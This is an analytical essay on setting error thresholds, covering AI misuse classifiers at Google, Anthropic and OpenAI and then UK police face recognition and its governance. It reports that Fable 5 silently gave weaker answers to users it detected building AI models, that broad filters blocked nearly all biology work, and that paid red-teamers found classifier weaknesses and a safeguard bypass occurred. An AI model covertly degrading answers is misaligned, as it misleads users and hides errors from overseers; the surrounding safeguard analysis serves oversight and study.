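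An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1. This seemed to produce fewer false positives but "extremely high" false negative rates, so Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5. They also tried fixed ceilings on the false positive rate, but found the sudden jumps in the results too confusing. The change of weight had these effects on the probe they selected for further study:

| Error | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
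|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks over a whole conversation missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |

In 10 million requests that include 100 short attacks, the lower weight would avoid about 49,000 wrongful blocks but miss eight more attacks. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 6,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. The comparison is approximate because the weights also determined which of 100 trained versions of the probe to keep, so the two columns may describe different versions.

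The weights can also change which filter scores best. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify each request. With a weight of 5 on misses, Flash had a lower overall error than the selected probe (2.04% against 2.64%). With a weight of 1, the probe had the lower error (0.88% against 1.32%). Flash's classifications were the same in both comparisons, since it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust.

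Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending Flash everything. The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The research informed filters that Google now runs on Gemini, though those filters may use different thresholds.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

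Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published error rates for its filters, measured on real traffic. The filters are called Constitutional Classifiers because a written set of rules, or constitution, defines what they should block. The versions tested covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That increase is only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

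Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on three newer designs and their own version of the older one. They also paid people to attack each system and counted the serious weaknesses found:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
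| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final design, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final design refused about a third less often than Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They also compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a drop of seven-eighths, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The older one is a share of conversations and the newer one a share of queries, and a filter can be triggered at many points in a long conversation. The final design also refuses more than the two intermediate ones, so its clearest advantage is that it needs less computation.

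The evidence that the final design stops more attacks is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the two classifiers in sequence. If the two designs were equally strong, testers would still have found one weakness or none in the final design about half the time. These counts also don't measure recall, because paid testers' queries are not a sample of real misuse.

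The system's overhead is low because a probe screens every exchange and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system blocks an exchange only if a weighted combination of the two scores is high enough, and it refuses about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passes on. The probe can therefore have a low threshold, since its false alarms mostly use extra computing time rather than cause refusals.

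These filters also have to check an answer while the model is still writing it, and a single alarm stops the answer. If each token, or word fragment, had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one stray high score is not treated as harm. Their loss function also penalises confident false alarms especially heavily.

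### Harmless requests that look harmful

An average over all traffic can hide how a filter treats people whose work resembles misuse. Needless-refusal tests measure this directly by collecting harmless requests that share words or subjects with harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues' hard negatives are a test of this kind, with security questions that experts wrote or checked and artificial conversations that discuss security without turning malicious:

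| Filter | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Probe designed with an AI system | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged harmless security questions more than 30 times as often as ordinary coding requests. It also missed 16% of short attacks, while Flash missed 8.6%, so Pro's lower rate of false flags is partly due to it flagging less readily than Flash. The test sets are small, with about 149 questions and 61 conversations judging by the percentages, so one conversation changes a score by 1.6 points.

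These models are from 2025, and newer ones may separate the two kinds of request better. Anthropic reports that the filter for a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, produces fewer false positives than the filter for its predecessor, Fable 5, did at launch. It also reports that the Fable 5.1 filter is still more likely to trigger than the one for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking. This follows the cost formula, since missed attacks are more harmful with a more capable model, which justifies a lower threshold.

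### Partial answers

A filter that can only allow or block must treat an ambiguous request as either harmless or harmful. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this works badly for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be safe when a detailed one would help an attacker. Their method, developed at OpenAI, trains a model based on whether its answers are safe, rather than teaching it to comply or refuse based on what the user seems to want.

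OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. A partial answer could explain the general principles and leave out the figures.

Suppose that refusing a legitimate user does 1 unit of harm and fully answering an attacker does 1,000. A partial answer costs the legitimate user 0.3, for the missing detail, and gives the attacker help worth 50. If p is the chance that the user is an attacker, the expected costs are:

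- Full answer: 1,000p
- Partial answer: 50p + 0.3(1 − p)
- Refusal: 1 − p

The model should answer fully when p is below about 0.03%, answer partially up to about 1.4%, and refuse above that. If it can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse from 0.1%. Allowing partial answers therefore helps legitimate users with a p between 0.1% and 1.4%, who would otherwise be refused, but gives less detail to those between 0.03% and 0.1%, who would otherwise get full answers.

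OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5 and reports that it improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training on refusals, especially for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. A gain on both would mean a better trade-off curve as well as a different operating point. But the benefit to a professional depends largely on what the model leaves out. A teacher explaining how toxins work may need only the general account, while a toxicologist probably knows it already and is asking for the details the model withholds.

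### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic took another middle course with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

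Switching to an older model instead of refusing makes each false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This favors a lower threshold. If a switch does a legitimate user a tenth as much harm as a refusal, and the older model gives an attacker no useful help, the best threshold falls by a factor of about 10. Anthropic set a cautious threshold. It expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

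The biology filter was even broader. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company considered misuse potentially catastrophic, and narrowing the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists therefore bore most of the burden of giving everyone else the model sooner.

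By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches fell by about 85%, and the drop was mostly on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on dangerous material, but the announcement includes no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more dangerous material than the old one did.

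The remaining 15% matters most to professionals. Fable 5 still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The loss could be large, since Anthropic reports that its own protein designers did parts of their work about 10 times faster with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Although a weaker model is a good substitute for a patient reading a blood test, it is a poor one for a researcher who needs abilities that only the stronger model has.

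Whether such a block counts as an error depends on who defines the error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, when a vaccine researcher's virology question goes to Opus 5, the block counts as correct even though the work is legitimate. As with Meta's changes to its rules, a company can lower its reported error rate by widening the range of uses it intends to block.

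Security workers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's support page says that Fable 5 and 5.1 can help with routine security tasks, but that users should expect frequent switches on offensive techniques such as building exploits. Soon after the launch, the French trade article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reported complaints that even simple code analysis set off the filters. These complaints show that such blocks happen, but they don't measure how often, and the same is true of appeals against removed posts.

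The company was also under pressure to let less misuse through. The US had imposed export controls after the discovery of a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This figure measures recall on that technique alone, so it doesn't show how much other misuse gets through.

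Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that at launch Fable 5 gave weaker answers, without notice, to people it detected developing advanced language models. Users who aren't told may trust a weakened answer when they could otherwise have rephrased the question, complained or used another tool, and the company will hear of few of its mistakes.

Anthropic's longer-term approach for professionals is to vet them. Approved security organisations can use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, and a separate programme offers life scientists looser biology filters. Evidence about who is asking can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker even when their requests are identical. Vetting may also make mistakes, by turning away an independent researcher or admitting an impostor.

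### Withholding new models until the filters improve

In November 2026, Anthropic stopped relying on broad filters to release its newest models early. Its chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

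For the public, an unreleased model is equivalent to one with a filter that blocks every request. People keep the older models, but nobody can use the new abilities, whether for misuse or for legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it had judged that blocking nearly all of biology was better than making everyone wait. The November decision reverses that choice for more capable models. Because the filters are inadequate, every prospective user has to wait, including the programmers and office workers whom the Fable 5 filters had rarely affected.

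## Who sets the balance

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it alone decided how many biologists to turn away in order to stop a few attackers. Someone makes a similar choice for every system with a threshold, often without realising it. Philosophers of science argued about who should make such choices long before these systems existed.

### Whether scientists can leave the choice to others

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging how bad errors would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on the harm a mistake would do. For example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles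 has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One finding may also inform several decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single verdict on its safety would suit both. Elkan's advice to fraud teams divides the work in the same way. The model estimates probabilities, and the bank then applies its own costs.

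Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and that could be wrong too. Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about whether borderline changes were tumours. Counting the borderline changes as tumours risks overstating the danger, and leaving them out risks missing it. Any probability calculated from the slides depends on that judgment.

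Fraud scores depend on similar judgments. Suppose 1,000 payments have the same record, and 50 are clearly fraudulent while another 50 are disputes that could be fraud or a customer's change of mind. A well-calibrated model scores all 1,000 payments at 10% if the labellers count the disputes as fraud, and at 5% if they don't. A bank with a break-even probability of 9.1% will block all of them in the first case and none in the second, even though the labellers may not know the bank's costs.

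Jeffrey's advice is still worth following, because a probability leaves more of the decision to the bank than a yes or no does. But the bank can't claim to have made the whole decision itself until it knows how the labellers treated doubtful cases.

### The criminal law's ratio

Criminal lawyers have argued openly for centuries about how to weigh wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Benjamin Franklin later put the number at 100. If convicting an innocent person is 10 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting minimizes expected harm only when the probability of guilt is at least 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. With Franklin's number, the threshold is 99%.

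Some people misread Blackstone's maxim as a ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. Courts that wrongly acquit 100 people and wrongly convict 10 match that ratio, but so do courts that wrongly acquit 1,000 and wrongly convict 100. Judges generally refuse to turn "beyond reasonable doubt" into a percentage. Still, people can dispute the maxim because it has a number and a known author. Operators of AI systems rarely publish a comparable number or say who chose it.

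### From labels to liability

In practice, people fix the balance at several points, and few of them see both kinds of error:

| Point | Who decides | What they see | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Labellers and whoever writes their instructions | Individual cases, but often not how the model will use them | People whose cases resemble the doubtful ones |
| Loss function | Engineers | Error rates on training and test data | Users, and anyone harmed by a missed case |
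| Software default | Authors of a software library | None of the cases | People judged by systems whose builders kept the default |
| Vendor's setting | The company that sells the system | Test results and customers' complaints | The public the customer deals with |
| Customer's setting | Managers at a bank, hospital or police force | Their own costs and workload | Customers, patients or suspects, and victims of missed cases |
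| Daily use | An officer, nurse or moderator | One case and perhaps its score | The person in that case, and others waiting for attention |
| Quotas | Senior managers | Totals of targets, leads or removals | People with borderline scores |
| Law and liability | Legislators, regulators and courts | Reported losses and the arguments of interested parties | Whoever the rules leave with the loss |

A later decision about the balance can override an earlier one. Google's engineers chose weights for their Gemini probes, but a product team could still set a different threshold. Israeli officers reportedly lowered a threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which did not require changing the model. Britain's reimbursement rules did not mention thresholds, but they gave banks a reason to change theirs.

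The person handling the case often decides the balance. If a vendor recommends a strict match threshold but an investigator reviews the five closest matches whatever their scores, the investigator has overridden the threshold. A vendor's careful recommendation can therefore have no effect on how people use its product.

### Amazon's default setting

A dispute of this kind arose in July 2018 over Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it, at Amazon's default confidence setting of 80%, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%, with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the wrong matches involved people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

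Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was suitable for recognising everyday objects, and that it advised police to use at least 95%. It soon raised that advice to 99% and reported that its own test at that level had produced no wrong matches, even with a much larger collection of faces. The ACLU objected that Amazon set 80% as the default and did not make police change it. In 2019 a sheriff's office in Oregon, an early customer, said it did not use a threshold.

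Neither result showed how many genuine matches the stricter setting would miss. The ACLU's test could only produce false positives, because it compared members of Congress with people who had been arrested. Amazon suspended police use of its face matching in 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

### How British police raised a threshold and lowered it again

Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. Police can search it for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera. The software returns the closest photographs that score above a threshold. A false negative is a search that fails to find a person who is in the database. A false positive is a search that returns somebody else when the person sought is not in the database. The unknown suspect loses nothing from a false positive, but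 the person in the returned photograph may become a suspect.

The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. It measured recall on 3,513 searches for people in the database and false positives on 3,914 searches for people who were not:

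| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The last two columns give false positive rates. If half of all searches are for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 adds about 1.6 false positives for each extra correct match. The figure is about six for Black women and far less than one for white women, so the same threshold change has very different effects on different groups. Results also differ by group at a strict threshold. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but recall was 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

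According to a minister's written answer (Jones, 2026, *Police*), the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, saw the first findings in March 2024, and its ministers learned of the bias that October. Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. Their response became public in December 2025, when Wilding and Boffey reported on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council first ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads".

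The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council's documents describe this as a significant loss of "operational effectiveness". But a possible match may be the wrong person, so the fall alone can't show how much the police lost. Police run about 25,000 searches a month. Two invented scenarios would both produce the reported percentages:

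| Searches per month | Few suspects in the database | Many suspects in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect is in the database | 3,750 | 15,000 |
| Correct matches, lower threshold | 3,700 | 13,800 |
| Wrong matches, lower threshold | 10,300 | 200 |
| Correct matches, higher threshold | 3,450 | 3,450 |
| Wrong matches, higher threshold | 50 | 50 |

In the first scenario, the higher threshold would have lost 250 correct matches a month and prevented 10,250 wrong ones. In the second, it would have lost 10,350 correct matches and prevented only 150 wrong ones. The forces' complaint makes sense in the second scenario but very little sense in the first.

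There is some evidence for each. The laboratory's photographs of volunteers were mostly clear, and blurred security camera images probably score lower, so a strict threshold could lose many more genuine matches in practice than in the test. But the national database is about 100 times larger than the test one, so each search has more chances to match a stranger. If those chances were independent, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19%. The police would have to follow up a random sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed to settle the question.

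### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review every result before anyone takes further action. It also said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. Its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the database. That figure is for "the operational setting used by police", which the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose. If it comes from the same results, the setting was probably 0.80 or lower, and the false positive rate for Black women in that test would then have been at least 9.9%.

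Human review can justify a low threshold, because a wrong match discarded at a desk does little harm. But the reviewers have to be very accurate, and the laboratory did not test them. In the first scenario above, reviewers who wrongly accepted 1% of the false matches would send investigators after about 100 innocent people a month.

The police inspectorate has since examined them. Its November 2026 report found that some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. The inspectors also found custody photographs that the police should have deleted, so some people who should not have been in the database risked a false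 match.

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but that is weak reassurance. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says police do not log their use of the technology, and a person who becomes a suspect may never learn that a face search was the reason.

Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software. The total may not cover exactly the same searches as the police chiefs' earlier figures, but 74% is so far above 14% that the stricter setting was almost certainly not in general use.

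The Home Office had expected the replacement software to be operational in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) lists it as available for forces to adopt from 2027. In its earlier summary, the department said police "can" use the new software at settings with no significant demographic variation. The old software also has such a setting for false positives, since it produced none at 0.90, but the police chose not to keep a stricter threshold. Better software should lose fewer matches at a fair setting, but someone will still have to choose that setting.

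### What the law requires

The inspectors found no comprehensive law on police face recognition in Britain. Public bodies have a general duty to have "due regard" to equality, but it does not set a threshold or specify who should choose one. In November 2026 the government announced a new watchdog, independent testing for bias and a legal code of practice. The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. The announcement does not mention who would set or approve thresholds. Some official rules for live cameras that scan passers-by do address settings. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes rules that include accuracy thresholds.

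The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most police face searches. It does not bind British police at home, but it is the most detailed general law on the subject. Its main requirements are:

- **Accuracy.** The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare the level and the measures used (Article 15). It must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it has defined in advance (Article 9).
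- **Transparency.** The provider's instructions must tell the organisation using the system about its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups (Article 13).
- **Oversight.** People must be able to understand, disregard and override the system's output (Article 14). For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a country may exempt its police if it considers this disproportionate.
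- **Use.** The organisation using the system must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it (Article 26). Police need authorisation to search recorded images for a particular suspect, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect, which is the main purpose of the British searches.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which most of these duties would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for policing and other listed uses, so when a police force must comply depends on that proposal.

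None of these articles assigns the choice of operating point to a particular person or body. A provider could declare recall and false positive rates at five thresholds, as the National Physical Laboratory did, and let each customer pick one. A police force could then choose a threshold of 0.75 over 0.85 and still be following the instructions. The duty to define thresholds before testing comes closest to requiring an explicit choice, but it falls on the provider, who may know little about how bad each error would be in a particular town. Judging what accuracy is "appropriate" also requires weighing one kind of error against the other, and the Act gives no ratio for doing so.

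### Publishing both error rates

The simplest proposal is to make organisations publish both error rates. The laboratory's report shows how useful this can be, because anyone can use it to see what a lower threshold gains and which groups it harms. But the police have not disclosed their threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies to the police.

Publishing only one type of error is much less informative. Police in Western Australia say that a five-month trial of live cameras scanned about 1.38 million faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. These figures don't show how many wanted people passed the cameras unrecognised.

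Regulators also need the figures. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

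### Recording the cost ratio and its author

An organisation could also record how bad it considers each error, who decided this and when. The police chiefs' documents give a reason for lowering the threshold, but the reported extracts contain no estimate of correct matches lost or false matches avoided. If the choice had been between 0.85 and 0.80, the record might have stated that a missed match was at least 1.6 times as bad as a false lead, and six times as bad when the suspect was a Black woman, and an official might have hesitated to sign off on the second figure.

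South Wales Police has part of such a procedure. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the force uses a threshold of 0.64 for its live cameras, and that officers can lower it only "with a full rationale" in their application. A written reason is not as good as a ratio, but it at least shows who wanted the change.

There is little direct evidence that such records improve decisions. A manager can choose a threshold first and then invent a ratio to justify it. The record would be more useful if the organisation had to make it before seeing how many leads each threshold produced, much as researchers register a hypothesis before collecting data.

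### Asking the people affected

Surveys can produce usable ratios. In a survey of 479 American women, published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues found that 63% thought 500 or more false positives in breast screening were reasonable for each life saved, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. For someone who accepts 500, a positive result is worth acting on if it has about a 0.2% chance of saving a life. For someone who accepts 10,000, the threshold is 0.01%. The women tolerated far more false alarms than someone who weighed false alarms and misses equally would, but they disagreed by a factor of at least 20.

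Averaging people's answers cannot settle a disagreement that large. Patients can sometimes choose for themselves whether to have a test, but a police database needs one threshold for everybody, or at least one for each type of search. Flores and colleagues proposed comparing systems over a range of plausible ratios, and survey answers could be used to set that range. If one setting did well across most of the range, people would not have to agree on a single ratio.

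The choice of survey respondents also matters. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found that a majority considered wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. Under the cost formula, that view would lower the standard for conviction from Blackstone's 91% to 50%. Most respondents probably don't expect to be accused of a crime. If a police force asked the general public how many false leads to accept, it might get a similar answer from people who are not in its database. It would need to survey people with custody photographs and victims of crime separately, and report both results.

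General opinion research is a poor guide to where a threshold should be set. The government drew on a survey of 3,920 adults for its consultation on new powers, described in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The survey covered how acceptable people found face recognition and what concerned them about it. Someone who finds the technology acceptable if it is accurate may want fewer innocent suspects, fewer missed criminals or both. Setting a threshold requires knowing how many innocent suspects people would accept to avoid missing one criminal.

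### Independent approval of changes

The British police chiefs raised the threshold and then lowered it within about a month, without telling the ICO about the bias. If an outside body had to approve such changes, the chiefs would have had to explain why the lost leads mattered more than the false matches. That body would need to be one that isn't judged by the number of leads, since forces had complained about that number.

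Approval also slows down changes that protect people. If the council had needed permission to raise the threshold in September 2024, officers might have kept using the biased setting while they waited. One solution is to let an organisation immediately reduce the harm to the people it acts on, but require approval before it reverses the change. That works for face search, where police still have other ways of finding suspects. It would be dangerous for a sepsis alarm, where a stricter threshold may leave patients untreated, so changes in either direction need review.

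Audits without a power of approval are easier to introduce. The ICO made 107 recommendations in its audits of five police forces, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police had paused its live cameras before its audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Internal control can therefore work, but it depends on a force's willingness to stop using a tool it finds useful.

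### Whether publication helps people evade detection

Organisations often object that publishing a threshold would help people get around it. This objection is strong when people can see and easily change the quantity the threshold applies to. If a bank announced that it reviewed every transfer above £1,000, thieves would keep each transfer below that amount.

The objection is much weaker for face search. A burglar who learns that the threshold is 0.80 still doesn't know what score a security camera's picture will produce, and a mask works at any threshold. Despite this objection, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police publish their live-camera thresholds, and Essex Police publishes its own with an explanation. The police chiefs and the Home Office have kept the national database's threshold secret, although a suspect caught on an old recording can do even less to avoid a match than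 a passer-by who sees a police camera ahead.

Fraud teams and AI companies have a better case for secrecy, because attackers can send thousands of slightly different requests and learn from what gets through. These teams and companies can still publish their error rates, because an attacker can't use them to work out how to lower a score. An attacker who knows that a filter misses 5% of weapons questions, for example, still doesn't know which ones. The company could give the threshold, and its reasons for choosing it, to a regulator in confidence.
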